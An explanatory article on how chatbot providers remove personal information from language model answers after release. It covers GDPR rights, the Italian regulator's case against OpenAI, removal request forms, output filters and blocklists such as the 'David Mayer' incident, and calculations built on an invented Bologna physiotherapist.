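# Removing personal information from a language model's outputs after release, in response to objections and flags

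## What is post-deployment removal, and why do language models need it?

Post-deployment removal means taking personal information out of a language model's answers after the model has been released, as people object to it. A company trains a model on a large body of text and builds it into a service such as a chatbot. Some people discover that the chatbot gives out information about them, and they object. Users and the company's own reviewers flag other answers as inappropriate. The company can block the information before it reaches the user, train the model further to stop producing it, or leave the data out when it next trains a model from scratch. This process repeats as new objections come in and the company releases new versions of the model.

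Most of the terms used here come from European data protection law. *Personal data* means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The information can be false, so a made-up crime attributed to a real person is personal data about that person. The *provider* is the company that trains the model or runs the service and is legally responsible for it. A *requester* is someone who asks the provider to stop its model from giving out information about them.

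Paola Ferri, an invented example, is a physiotherapist in Bologna who has never used a chatbot. One of her patients asks a chatbot about her. The answer correctly gives the street and house number where she lived until 2019, but it also falsely says that a court convicted her of insurance fraud in 2016. She has never been on trial. She wants both claims removed, which poses two quite different problems.

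### How training stores a fact

A language model consists of *weights*, which are numbers (billions of them, in a large model), and a fixed procedure that uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Strictly, the unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training sets the weights. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the next token in some passage of training text, and the training software compares them with the token that really comes next. The usual measure of error is the loss:

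loss = −ln p(next token | preceding tokens)

A correct token that got a probability of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6, and one that got 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7. The software shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss, then moves on to more text.

Suppose the training text includes an old web page with the address of a fictional person, Paola Ferri. Training on that page changes a great many weights slightly, which makes her street a little more probable after her name. Each additional copy of the page repeats the effect. But the same weights also change for every recipe and court report in the data, and what any one weight contributes to her address depends on the others, so no weight is specific to her.

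OpenAI gave a similar account to Italy's data protection authority. According to the authority's decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024), OpenAI said at a hearing that its model does not rely on a database but consists of strings of numbers that tend to link each word to the most probable next one. OpenAI also argued that data is dematerialised once it has been turned into tokens for training. This second argument is harder to accept because models memorise some of their training data exactly or almost exactly, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Turning someone's address into tokens does little to protect them if a prompt can still retrieve it word for word.

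Personal information is easier to remove from a database than from a language model. If a professional association wants to delete the invented Paola Ferri from its membership list, a clerk finds her row, deletes it and checks that it has gone. Nobody else's row changes. Delisting a search result is nearly as simple, because the search engine stops showing a link in searches for a person's name while the page itself stays online. Disputes over delisting are about who qualifies and how they apply, since nobody doubts that the search engine can remove the link. *Diritto all'oblio* (Adnkronos, 2026) reported in October 2026 that a Milan court had ordered Google to let people submit documents with their delisting requests and to give understandable reasons for refusals.

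With a model, it is unclear whether the provider can delete the data at all. Bogen and colleagues write that there is no clean way to find one training example in a model's weights and delete it. The provider can instead delete the example from the training text, as it would from a database, and train a new model on the rest. Retraining is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models, and thousands of people might request deletion. The provider could handle requests in batches, but it might still have to retrain the same model many times. These problems have led to interest in *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, preferably without repeating the whole training run.

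### Memorised, made up or looked up

A personal statement in a chatbot's answer can come from three places, and a remedy that works for one may do nothing for another.

*Memorisation* is the storing of training text or facts in the weights so that prompts can bring them out. The old address of the invented Paola Ferri is a likely example. A page stated it, training made the model likely to produce it, and a question about her retrieves it. If the address is memorised, the provider can try to remove it from the model by unlearning it or by dropping the page from the next training run. The provider can also leave the weights alone and catch the address with an *output filter*, software outside the model that checks an answer before the user sees it.

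*Hallucination* is the generation of a false statement as if it were fact. The model produces it by the same calculation that produces the address. It continues a sentence that begins "In 2016 Paola Ferri was" with text that resembles its training data, where a name, a year and a past-tense verb are often followed by an account of a court case. No page reports her conviction, so the provider has no page to delete. Retraining the model without any of the documents that mention her would not guarantee that the claim disappears either, because models generalise beyond their training data, as Bogen and colleagues point out. The provider can instead block the fraud story or train the model further on better answers about her, which is known as *fine-tuning* when the set of examples is small and chosen for the purpose.

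The third possibility is a web page that the system fetched while answering. Many chatbots run a search, add the results to the model's input and compose an answer from them. The address might then come from a clinic's neglected staff page and might never have been in the model's weights. Unlearning would not help, because the model would keep copying the address from the page. Instead, the page needs to be changed, or the system needs to be stopped from fetching the page or repeating the address. If the model has memorised the address, however, taking down the clinic's page will not remove it from the weights.

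Real cases are less clear-cut. The fraud conviction might belong to another Paola Ferri, and the model might have taken it from an accurate newspaper report and attached it to the wrong woman. Part of a sentence might also come from a search result and the rest from the model's weights. The requester and her patient usually can't tell from the answer alone where the information came from, and the provider may have to test the model with search switched off.

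Cleaning the data before release is not enough. According to Garante Privacy, OpenAI told the Italian authority that over 99 per cent of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. OpenAI said it had left out sites that hold large volumes of personal data, but could not exclude all personal information because the model needs it to learn how language works and to understand users' questions. The authority estimated that the data could concern the entire Italian population. Even a perfectly clean training set would not have prevented the false conviction, which was never in the data.

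### The rights behind a request

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives a requester three rights that matter most here.

*Rectification* (Article 16) is the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay, and incomplete data completed. It applies to the false conviction but does not help with an old address that the chatbot correctly describes as old.

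*Erasure* (Article 17), often called the right to be forgotten, applies on listed grounds, such as when the provider no longer needs the data, has processed it unlawfully, or must comply with an objection. Exceptions include freedom of expression and information, legal obligations, certain research purposes and legal claims. Machine-learning researchers often read Article 17 as covering trained models as well as training data, but Bogen and colleagues say this is still very much open to debate.

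*Objection* (Article 21) applies when a provider justifies using the data by its own "legitimate interests", the basis OpenAI chose for training. The requester gives reasons based on her particular situation. The provider must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. A convicted politician who objects to accurate reports of the conviction may well lose. A private person whose address is out of date, like the invented Paola Ferri, has a much better case.

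### The Italian case, 2023 to 2026

The Italian case began with a bug that, on 20 March 2023, showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's data protection authority, opened an inquiry that soon extended well beyond the bug. On 30 March it issued an urgent, provisional order for OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that the company had not told people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for training on that data, did not check users' ages, and ran a service that sometimes made false statements about people. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy.

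Two weeks later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out the authority's terms for lifting the restriction in nine points. Most concern notices, legal bases and age checks, but two outline post-deployment removal. OpenAI had to give people connecting from Italy, whether or not they used ChatGPT, a tool for objecting to the use of their data in training and in running the service. It also had to give them a tool for correcting false personal data in ChatGPT's output, or for having the data erased if correction was impossible with current technology.

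Service resumed on 28 April. Cyprus Mail (2023) reported that users in the European Union could use a new form to object to their personal data being used for training. According to the Garante's summary, quoted in VelvetMag (2023), people could have information deleted if they considered it wrong, but OpenAI said it was technically unable to correct errors for the time being.

By the hearing in April 2024, OpenAI had given a fuller account of its method, which Garante Privacy's decision records. When someone reports an error about themselves, OpenAI tries to correct it by further training, and if that fails, it filters the information out of ChatGPT's answers. When someone asks for erasure, a dedicated team weighs the request against other people's rights. If the team grants the request, ChatGPT no longer returns the data in conversations, and OpenAI filters it out when training future models.

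OpenAI also said at the hearing that it had received no complaints or requests from people exercising their rights between November 2022 and March 2023, and inferred that users had come to no harm. This is weak evidence. In those months, as the company confirmed, people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to opt out, and its privacy policy gave them no information about the use of their data for training. Someone like the invented Paola Ferri could hardly have complained about an answer she had never seen, from a service she did not use. Any system that waits for objections has the same problem, because only people who find out can object.

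On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Of this, €9 million was for the missing legal basis, lack of transparency and absence of age checks, €5.68 million was for failing to run an information campaign as ordered, and €320,000 was for not notifying the Garante of the March 2023 breach. None of the fine was for false statements about people, a problem the Garante called far from resolved. It sent that part of the file to the Irish Data Protection Commission because it considered the infringement ongoing and OpenAI by then had an establishment in Ireland.

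The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order on OpenAI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that OpenAI had raised ten grounds and that the court ruled on the first alone, jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border processing. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were under way. The Garante argued that it kept its power over infringements completed before that date, but the court held that the entire case should have moved to Ireland, whatever the type of infringement.

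Legal scholars writing for AI Regulation find this reasoning unpersuasive. They stress that OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time of the alleged breaches, and they see a possible gap in enforcement around the launch of new products. The Garante has temporarily removed the text of its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* because of the judgment, according to a notice on the decision's web page. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, and it was never asked to consider the question of false personal data.

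### Suppressed or erased

In 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked OpenAI to erase personal information where correction was impossible. For the model already in service, OpenAI responded by keeping the information out of conversations. This is *output suppression*, which prevents certain information from appearing in answers, whether or not the weights still hold it. Erasure from the weights, by contrast, would mean that the data no longer influence the model at all.

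Filtering a model's outputs and erasing information from its weights can each prevent some outputs that the other would not. The invented Paola Ferri might never see her address in an answer again if a filter blocked her name and old street. But the weights could still contain the address, and it could appear in response to a question the filter does not recognise, or in a second product built on the same model without the filter. Erasing the address from the weights would prevent this, but the chatbot could still fetch it from a web page or invent another conviction.

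Providers lean towards suppression for practical reasons. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods for language models, explains that true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters, which is hard at scale and may make the model less useful, and that complete, irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee anyway. Suppression can act on the user's question, the model's internal calculations, or the scores it uses to pick the next word, and it is faster than training a new model. The Rome judgment leaves open whether suppression satisfies the GDPR. The procedure for erasure requests that OpenAI described to the Garante removes the data from conversations and from the training of later models, but does not change the weights of the model currently in use.

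## How does an objection or a flag become a change in the system?

People who want a chatbot to stop giving out information about them usually fill in a privacy form. Users who think an answer is inappropriate can flag it with a button in the chat, whether or not the answer is about them. OpenAI explains its form and how it reviews requests on its help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*.

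### Filing the request

The form is in OpenAI's privacy portal, and people can use it without a ChatGPT account. The requester provides a contact email, proof of identity such as a government-issued ID, the personal details that appear in ChatGPT's answers, links to the chats, and detailed reasons for removal. OpenAI also recommends including the address of any web page that the chats cite. A legal representative can file for someone else but may have to document that authority.

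The chat links are awkward for someone like the invented Paola Ferri, who has never used a chatbot. Her patient could share his chat, but that would also reveal whatever else he asked in it. She could instead ask ChatGPT about herself, but the same question may get different answers, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains. If one answer in ten contained the false fraud conviction, she would have about a 65 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and she might give up before the tenth.

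Checking identity makes it harder to have someone else's information removed, but it also means that a woman who wants a company to give out less about her has to send it her identity card. OpenAI's removal page says the company will require an ID or alternative proof, while its page on model development says only that it may ask in some cases. CNIL, France's data protection authority, is stricter with providers. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) says, in its advice on training data, that an organisation may ask for proof only if it has reasonable doubts that the data belong to the applicant. Such doubts will be common with names, since several people in Italy could easily be called Paola Ferri.

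### Privacy against public interest

OpenAI then weighs the requester's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers whether the person has a public or professional role, whether the information is accurate, how old and how sensitive it is, and what harm it might do. Information about someone who was a child at the time gets more protection. Information from an official register may be of public interest, though not necessarily forever. For criminal allegations, OpenAI considers the outcome of the proceedings and how much time has passed. No single factor is decisive, but one that is given a lot of weight can override several others.

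The invented Paola Ferri's old address should be an easy case, since her patients have no need to know where she used to live.

Getting the invented conviction removed is harder than it looks, because OpenAI judges accuracy from the material the requester sends and says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts. The physiotherapist therefore has to show that something never happened, perhaps with a certificate from the criminal records office. If the reviewer is not persuaded, other factors count against her. One is whether the information helps users assess professional services. A conviction for insurance fraud would matter to her patients, which makes the false claim very harmful but would also be a good reason to keep it if it were true. Her request therefore depends heavily on the documents she can provide.

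OpenAI may refuse a request if it cannot verify the relevant information, if the request does not concern personal information that it processes, if a legal exemption applies, or if it has another lawful reason. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) says that the company considers requests to correct or remove false statements in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models", so it could still tell someone with a good legal case that it cannot correct the model. Anyone dissatisfied can complain to their *supervisory authority*, the public body that enforces data protection law in their country.

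One public figure complained through the Austrian privacy organisation noyb. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* reported that OpenAI had refused his request to correct or delete false information. According to the article, blocking every prompt containing his name was possible but too cumbersome to be a lasting solution. On its removal form at the time, OpenAI warned that a request did not guarantee removal and that it might not process incomplete forms.

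### From approval to a changed answer

If OpenAI approves a request, the information is supposed to stop appearing in ChatGPT's answers. On its help page, OpenAI does not explain how it does this. It does not mention filters or further training, or say whether staff test the result or whether the removal carries over to the next model. The page also omits what OpenAI told the Italian authority about its methods in 2024.

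To choose a measure, the provider needs to find out where the information came from. CNIL recommends that developers of generative models keep a procedure for this, such as a list of carefully chosen prompts to run on the model. Developers can also ask the requester for the prompts that produced her data. The data may also come from a collection of documents attached to the chatbot, and CNIL holds whoever added the collection responsible for it. If a chain of clinics loaded an old staff list into its own chatbot, someone on the list would have to take her request to the clinics.

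Once the measure is in place, the provider can run the same prompts again, preferably along with some reworded versions, and release the change if the address no longer appears. A filter takes effect as soon as the provider switches it on in its own service, but new weights have to reach everyone who runs the model. CNIL says the provider must supply the updated version to its users, if necessary under a contract that obliges them to use only a regularly updated version, and should encourage holders of earlier versions to delete or replace them.

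Replacing a released model with a cleaned version is much easier for a company that runs the model on its own computers than for one that offers its weights for download, as the French provider Mistral AI does. According to its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Mistral AI collects the usernames and email addresses of people who download its models from the hosting site Hugging Face, partly to tell them about new models. It could therefore tell them about a cleaned version, but it would have no simple way to make sure they had deleted the old one.

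Providers also need to keep records to keep someone out of the next model, because a new crawl of the web may collect a page they dropped last time. CNIL suggests that developers could use "rejection lists" to avoid collecting the data of people who have objected, which means storing enough about those people to recognise them. OpenAI keeps an audit record of erasure requests to verify that it has complied, and Mistral AI keeps data about privacy requests for six years.

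### What other providers offer

The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) for Google's chatbot, and the questions and answers published with it, say that people may have the right, under laws such as the GDPR, to object to the use of their data or to have inaccurate data in Gemini's answers corrected. They can file a request in Google's help centre or choose "Report legal issue" from the menu under an answer.

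Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepts complaints about personal data in Claude's answers. It asks the requester for her name and email address, and for screenshots or details of the answer, the prompt, or the web addresses it refers to. In the invented case of Paola Ferri, a screenshot would work better than a chat link because her patient could send her one without sharing the whole conversation. Anthropic says it has limited ability to find a particular person in its training data, and that it may refuse a request if there is a public interest in the information. It says it will make "a reasonable effort" to correct false personal data in outputs, but that the complexity of language models may make this impossible.

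xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, makes almost the same offer. In its European privacy terms, it promises "reasonable efforts" to correct false personal information but warns that correction may not be feasible (xAI, 2025). People without an account can use its privacy portal. Account holders can also object in their settings to the use of their information for training, but that covers only information xAI gets from them, and would not stop Grok from repeating information about them from other sources.

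Meta's form now accepts fewer kinds of request than it used to. Gizmodo described an earlier version that let people ask to access, download, correct or delete personal information from third parties used in training, or raise a different issue. The newer form accepts only concerns about personal information in a Meta model's answers, according to Saltman's *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data*, a guide published by a company that sells software for deleting old posts. Saltman quotes Meta as saying that it does not let people access, download, correct or delete third-party data that it may use to develop its AI.

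Registered Facebook and Instagram users can also object to Meta's use of their data. When Meta prepared to train on the public data of adult European users in May 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) pointed out in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that these users could object at any time. For objections under the GDPR, Meta usually wants to know the person's reasons, which it considers alongside its own legitimate interests.

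Mistral AI offers the least to someone in the position of the invented Paola Ferri. Its policy lists the GDPR rights but warns that requests about training have "technical limitations", and it describes no procedure for removing a person from answers. *How can I exercise my GDPR rights?* is mainly for customers. Even to correct data other than account details, people must write from the email address they used to create their account, and she has no account. The opt-out from training covers a user's own prompts and the answers to them. She could still send a general privacy request, but she wouldn't know what would happen to it.

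Published figures do not show how often any of these procedures work. OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024 and denied 12,728 (1.7 per cent), according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). It also received 76,626 correction requests and denied 1,066. It responded in less than 72 hours on average, and its example of a reason for denial is that it could not verify the account. The fast responses and this example suggest that most requests were routine ones from account holders about their own accounts. OpenAI's figures do not list removals from ChatGPT's answers separately, so the low denial rate is little evidence of how the company weighs privacy against public interest. For 2025, xAI reports 65 deletion requests and no correction requests to its privacy team, counting only people who identified themselves as Californians.

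### What happens to a flag

A ChatGPT user who sees the address of Paola Ferri, an invented person, can tap the thumbs-down icon, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", as OpenAI explains. OpenAI also has a public web form, *Report Content*, for policy violations and illegal content. Automated systems and a trained team review reports about ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. The person an answer describes may not be the one who flags it, so the provider may never learn whether she minds.

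Software also raises flags. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models and blocklists among the tools that look for content that may break its rules. OpenAI has also built a detector for personal data called Privacy Filter. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) says the detector can tell an official business address from a private person's contact details, a distinction that a physiotherapist with a clinic and a home would need. But OpenAI describes using it to mask personal information in training data, not to check finished answers.

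The GDPR's deadlines do not apply to an ordinary flag. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services, gives users a separate way to report illegal content. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* directs users to a form for these reports but states no fixed deadline. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, reviewers sometimes find a different violation from the one reported, and sometimes they find none and close the report without further action. They might well find no violation in an accurate old address, so a stranger's report about it could fail even though an objection from the woman herself would succeed.

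OpenAI will soon have further duties under the same law. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026) reported that OpenAI had four months to comply with extra rules. These include annual independent audits and an assessment of risks to fundamental rights. The extra rules concern the service as a whole, so they would not settle an individual's complaint.

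A flag can also become training material. At Google, human reviewers read some chats, judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later answers. For example, if Gemini gave out the address of Paola Ferri, an invented private person, a reviewer might write a polite refusal to replace that answer. The original question and the new answer then form one training example. Fine-tuning on many such examples makes refusals more likely when people ask similar questions.

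OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of answers guide the training. The people include trainers, employees, outside testers, and users whose settings allow it. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

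If a refusal scores two points higher than an answer containing the address, the predicted chance that a person prefers the refusal is about 88 per cent. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with higher scores.

Both methods are meant to generalise. OpenAI trains its models to decline requests for private information about real people, such as addresses, and says in *Consumer privacy* that it continuously tests and updates these safeguards. One flag might therefore help protect thousands of people who never complained. But it does not guarantee that the model will withhold the address of the invented Paola Ferri, and training it to refuse requests for addresses may do nothing about the fraud story. An objection should fix her problem but may not fix anyone else's.

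A flagged chat contains the information that someone wanted to suppress, and flagging it can lead a company to store that information or train on it. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. It disconnects them from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, which protects the patient who asked the question but not the woman he asked about. Anthropic's training data includes conversations submitted as feedback or flagged for breaking its rules, according to its *Model training notice*, and Mistral AI and xAI also train on feedback. Unless someone removes her details first, a complaint about her address could put another copy of it into a training set.

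### One month, three months, one year

The legal deadline for responding to an objection is much shorter than the usual gap between full training runs. CNIL says a provider must respond as soon as possible and within one month. The provider can extend this by two months if requests are complex or numerous, for instance because they require retraining, but it must tell the requester. OpenAI says only that it responds within "applicable legal timelines".

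CNIL proposes handling requests in batches. The provider updates its training data, which it must still have, and periodically retrains the model on the corrected version. If the next retraining is too far off, it can use filters until then. CNIL also recommends telling requesters whether their request has been applied to the training data or to the model, especially when a correction to the data will not immediately affect the model in use. For example, the provider might write to Paola Ferri, an invented requester, that it has deleted the old page from its training data and blocked her address in the chatbot's answers, but that the current model may still contain the address.

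A hypothetical provider accepts 500 requests a month, spread evenly, and retrains its model once a year. Each request adds one entry to the filter's *blocklist*, the list of names or facts that must not appear in answers. (CNIL prefers general rules that catch personal data of any kind, but accepts a list as a fallback.) After twelve months the list has 12 × 500 = 6,000 entries. The wait for the next retraining ranges from almost nothing to almost a year, with an average of about six months. Without a filter, the provider could meet even the extended deadline only for the 1,500 requests that arrive in the last three months before retraining, so the other 4,500 depend on the filter.

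In practice, the wait is longer because training takes time. If the invented provider has to finalize its training data three months before releasing a new model, requests that arrive after that point have to wait for the following model. The average wait rises to nine months, and the blocklist reaches 7,500 entries just before each release. Retraining every three months, without that delay, would cut the average wait to a month and a half and the blocklist's peak to 1,500 entries, but the provider would have to pay for four training runs a year instead of one.

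Some entries will have to stay on the list even after a retraining. The new model may no longer generate the fictional Paola Ferri's old address, and the provider can delete that entry once it has checked. But the new model may still generate the false claim that she was convicted of fraud, so that entry has to stay. If one request in five concerns such a made-up claim, the provider may have to carry over 1,200 of the year's 6,000 entries to the next model, and another 1,200 the year after.

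## What can an output filter do, and where does it fail?

An output filter is the fastest way to keep someone's personal information out of a chatbot's answers, because it changes only what users see, not the model's weights. But most filters match words, so they can block text that uses the same words about someone else and miss text that reveals the same fact in different words.

### From blocklists to second models

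When a user asks a chatbot a question, the service adds its own standing instructions and sometimes web search results, then passes all the text to the model. The service then sends the model's answer to the user. The provider can intervene at any of these stages.

The simplest filter compares text with a blocklist and acts when it finds an exact match. OpenAI keeps such a list, according to the *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial privacy regulators. If OpenAI cannot correct a false statement about a person by fine-tuning, it adds verified details, such as the person's name, to the list. ChatGPT then won't respond to a question about a blocked name or show an answer that contains it.

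An output filter can check an answer against thousands of entries in a tiny fraction of a second, and an engineer can add an entry in minutes. The filter catches personal information whether the model memorised it, made it up or copied it from a web page, as long as the listed words appear. But chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still generating it, so if the blocked name comes up in the third sentence, the user has already read the first two. The provider can avoid this by holding back the whole answer until the check is complete, but this makes the chatbot slower.

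A detector looks for a type of information instead of particular words. Phone numbers and email addresses have regular formats, so a short pattern finds most of them. Names and street addresses are harder to find. The Italian word *ferri*, for instance, can be a surname or mean knitting needles. Developers therefore train a model to recognise names and addresses from context, a technique known as named entity recognition. A detector takes more computing power to run than a list and longer to build and test, but it needs no entry for each person. It can catch an address from any of the three sources, but it can't check whether a statement is true.

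OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which masks personal data in training text, is a detector of this kind. The Canadian findings appear to describe the same tool without naming it. OpenAI reported that, after fine-tuning on a small part of a public benchmark, the tool found 98 to 99 per cent of the personal information and wrongly flagged 3 to 6 per cent of the other text.

When few answers contain private details, even a low false-positive rate would make an output filter block many harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day, and one in a thousand contains a private person's details. At those error rates, a detector would find 98 per cent of these, catching 980 answers and missing 20. It would also flag 3 per cent of the other 999,000, so the filter would block or edit 29,970 harmless answers, and about 97 per cent of its interventions would be mistakes. The real rates on everyday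 chats could be quite different from those on a benchmark for masking tools.

A second language model can check each answer against a written rule, such as "Does this answer reveal where a private person lives or used to live?" It can recognise an address in an unusual wording, whatever the source. The provider can rewrite the rule in minutes, but running another model on every answer is expensive and adds a delay. The second model also lacks the information that Paola Ferri, the invented physiotherapist, was never convicted of fraud, so it would let through the claim that she was unless the rule covered all criminal allegations against private people or the provider gave it a note about her.

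The provider can also put the restriction in the instructions that the model receives with each question. This is not strictly a filter, since nothing checks the answer afterwards, and models do not always follow instructions. It takes minutes to set up and can affect statements from all three sources, but the instructions get longer with each request. If each of the 6,000 requests in the earlier example needed 30 tokens, the model would have to process 180,000 extra tokens for every question. The provider could add an instruction only when someone asks about the person concerned, but it would then need a list of names again. Unless an instruction rules out addresses altogether, it also has to name the street that the model should not reveal, and the model might repeat that name.

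OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that after someone asks for a correction, it can use a prompt to encourage the model to search the web before answering questions about that person. Searching seems to improve accuracy. On requests for short biographies of notable people, OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking had a hallucination rate of 1.0 per cent with browsing and 3.7 per cent without. Searching may help a private person much less, because no web page is likely to state, for example, that a physiotherapist has never been convicted of anything.

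Finally, the provider can exclude a web page from the search results it passes to the model. This requires little work and takes effect almost at once, but it affects only what the chatbot looks up, and another page might give the same address. When the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada put the same questions to both models, GPT-4 with web search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 without it. These were different models, so search may not account for the whole difference.

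### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT could not say "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) described how, when users asked who he was, the chatbot began to answer, then deleted its text and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response". Users soon found other names with the same effect. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* listed five: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

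A filter around ChatGPT blocked these names, but the model itself could produce all of them. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that they caused no problem in OpenAI's Playground, a site where developers test its models, or in its API, which other companies use to build products on those models.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold certain information about people to protect their privacy. Later it said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer. By Tuesday 3 December ChatGPT could say the name again, but the other five names still produced the error, and OpenAI did not explain why.

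There is good evidence of why Brian Hood's name broke ChatGPT. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery. He was the whistleblower who had exposed the misconduct. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, within the 28 days he had given it. About a month after Hood's threat, a commenter on Techdirt noticed that his name broke ChatGPT.

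The reasons for the other blocks are mostly guesswork. ChatGPT had accused Turley, an American law professor, of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. An objection would explain the block, but Turley said that he had not sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* noted that Turley and Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, had written extensively about ChatGPT. Scorza is an Italian lawyer who often uses himself to test data protection rules. Suing OpenAI was evidently not enough to get a name blocked, since ChatGPT could still write the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued the company over a false claim of embezzlement.

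The original David Mayer was even harder to identify. Some people suggested David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but he said he had not asked for removal, and ChatGPT could still discuss "David de Rothschild". Others suggested a historian who had died in 2023, whom officials had once confused with a Chechen terrorist using the same name as an alias. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* quoted an explanation from ChatGPT, citing privacy concerns, data biases and incomplete datasets. The explanation is not evidence, because a model can generate a plausible reason for a block without any record of why the company added it. The Canadian findings of 2026 make the theory of a list of objectors more credible, but they do not show who is on it.

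A blocked name could also interrupt tasks that had nothing to do with the person. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Someone could put a blocked name on a web page to stop ChatGPT from processing it, and Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, used a picture of an equation that also contained the name to end a chat. The user might not know what had gone wrong. A filter that checked only for false statements about Mayer would not have interrupted any of these tasks.

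### Two people who wanted a correction

Blocking someone's name is an especially poor response when they want the chatbot to say something accurate about them. In April 2024, Max Schrems complained through noyb, the organization he founded, because he wanted ChatGPT to stop giving a wrong date of birth for him. He confirmed to Fortune that he was the public figure in the complaint (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024). According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not block the date without also blocking other information about him. The complaint also accused OpenAI of not disclosing what data had led ChatGPT to the wrong date or where that data came from.

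Adding the wrong date to a blocklist would not have helped much, because if the model did not know Schrems's birthday, it might have given another wrong date. The filter would have needed to recognise and remove any date of birth given for him while leaving the dates of his lawsuits alone. A detector or second model could attempt this, so OpenAI's answer in 2024 reflects the tools it had at the time more than a permanent limit of filters.

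OpenAI has since told the Canadian regulators that it can block specific details about a public figure and still let ChatGPT give accurate information about them. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada welcomed this as an improvement, but had to rely on OpenAI's word because the company had refused to let investigators examine its systems. Blocking Schrems's date of birth would stop ChatGPT from giving a wrong date, but it would not make ChatGPT give the right one.

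The Austrian data protection authority passed noyb's complaint to its Irish counterpart in September 2024. The Irish authority was still handling it in March 2025, and no decision appears to have followed.

Łukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, had the same problem a year earlier. ChatGPT's biography of him gave the wrong title and date for one of his papers, and another answer credited him with articles he had not written. On 27 March 2023 he asked OpenAI what data it held about him and requested that it correct the details of the paper. OpenAI's replies appear in Gawronski's *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (2023), which Olejnik's lawyer filed with the Polish authority that August.

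OpenAI first told Olejnik that it considered his request complete because it had blocked ChatGPT from responding to questions containing his name. On 18 April it wrote that it could not change the incorrect statement, but offered to prevent ChatGPT from generating his name. It is unclear how this offer relates to the earlier block. Neither measure would have revealed to him what data OpenAI held, and both would have hidden accurate information about his research. In *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity*, Olejnik called the attempt to comply by blocking "an obvious misunderstanding".

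The Polish authority opened an investigation (Reuters, *Poland investigates OpenAI over privacy concerns*). In May 2025, its president expected to announce the outcome soon (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*), but no decision seems to have been published since.

### One objector and 399 namesakes

Suppose 400 people share the name of the fictional Paola Ferri, and only the physiotherapist objects. If the provider blocks the name, the chatbot can no longer answer questions about the other 399. One of them might be a novelist who wants readers to find her books. If users ask 1,000 questions a month about people with this name, and ten are about the physiotherapist, the filter blocks 990 answers about other people. It also prevents new patients from using the chatbot to find the physiotherapist's clinic.

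The provider could narrow the rule by blocking the name only when "Bologna" or "physiotherapist" also appears in the conversation. If either word applies to three of the 400 women who share the name, the rule affects only two women besides the requester. But if four of the ten monthly conversations about the requester mention neither word, the filter misses those four.

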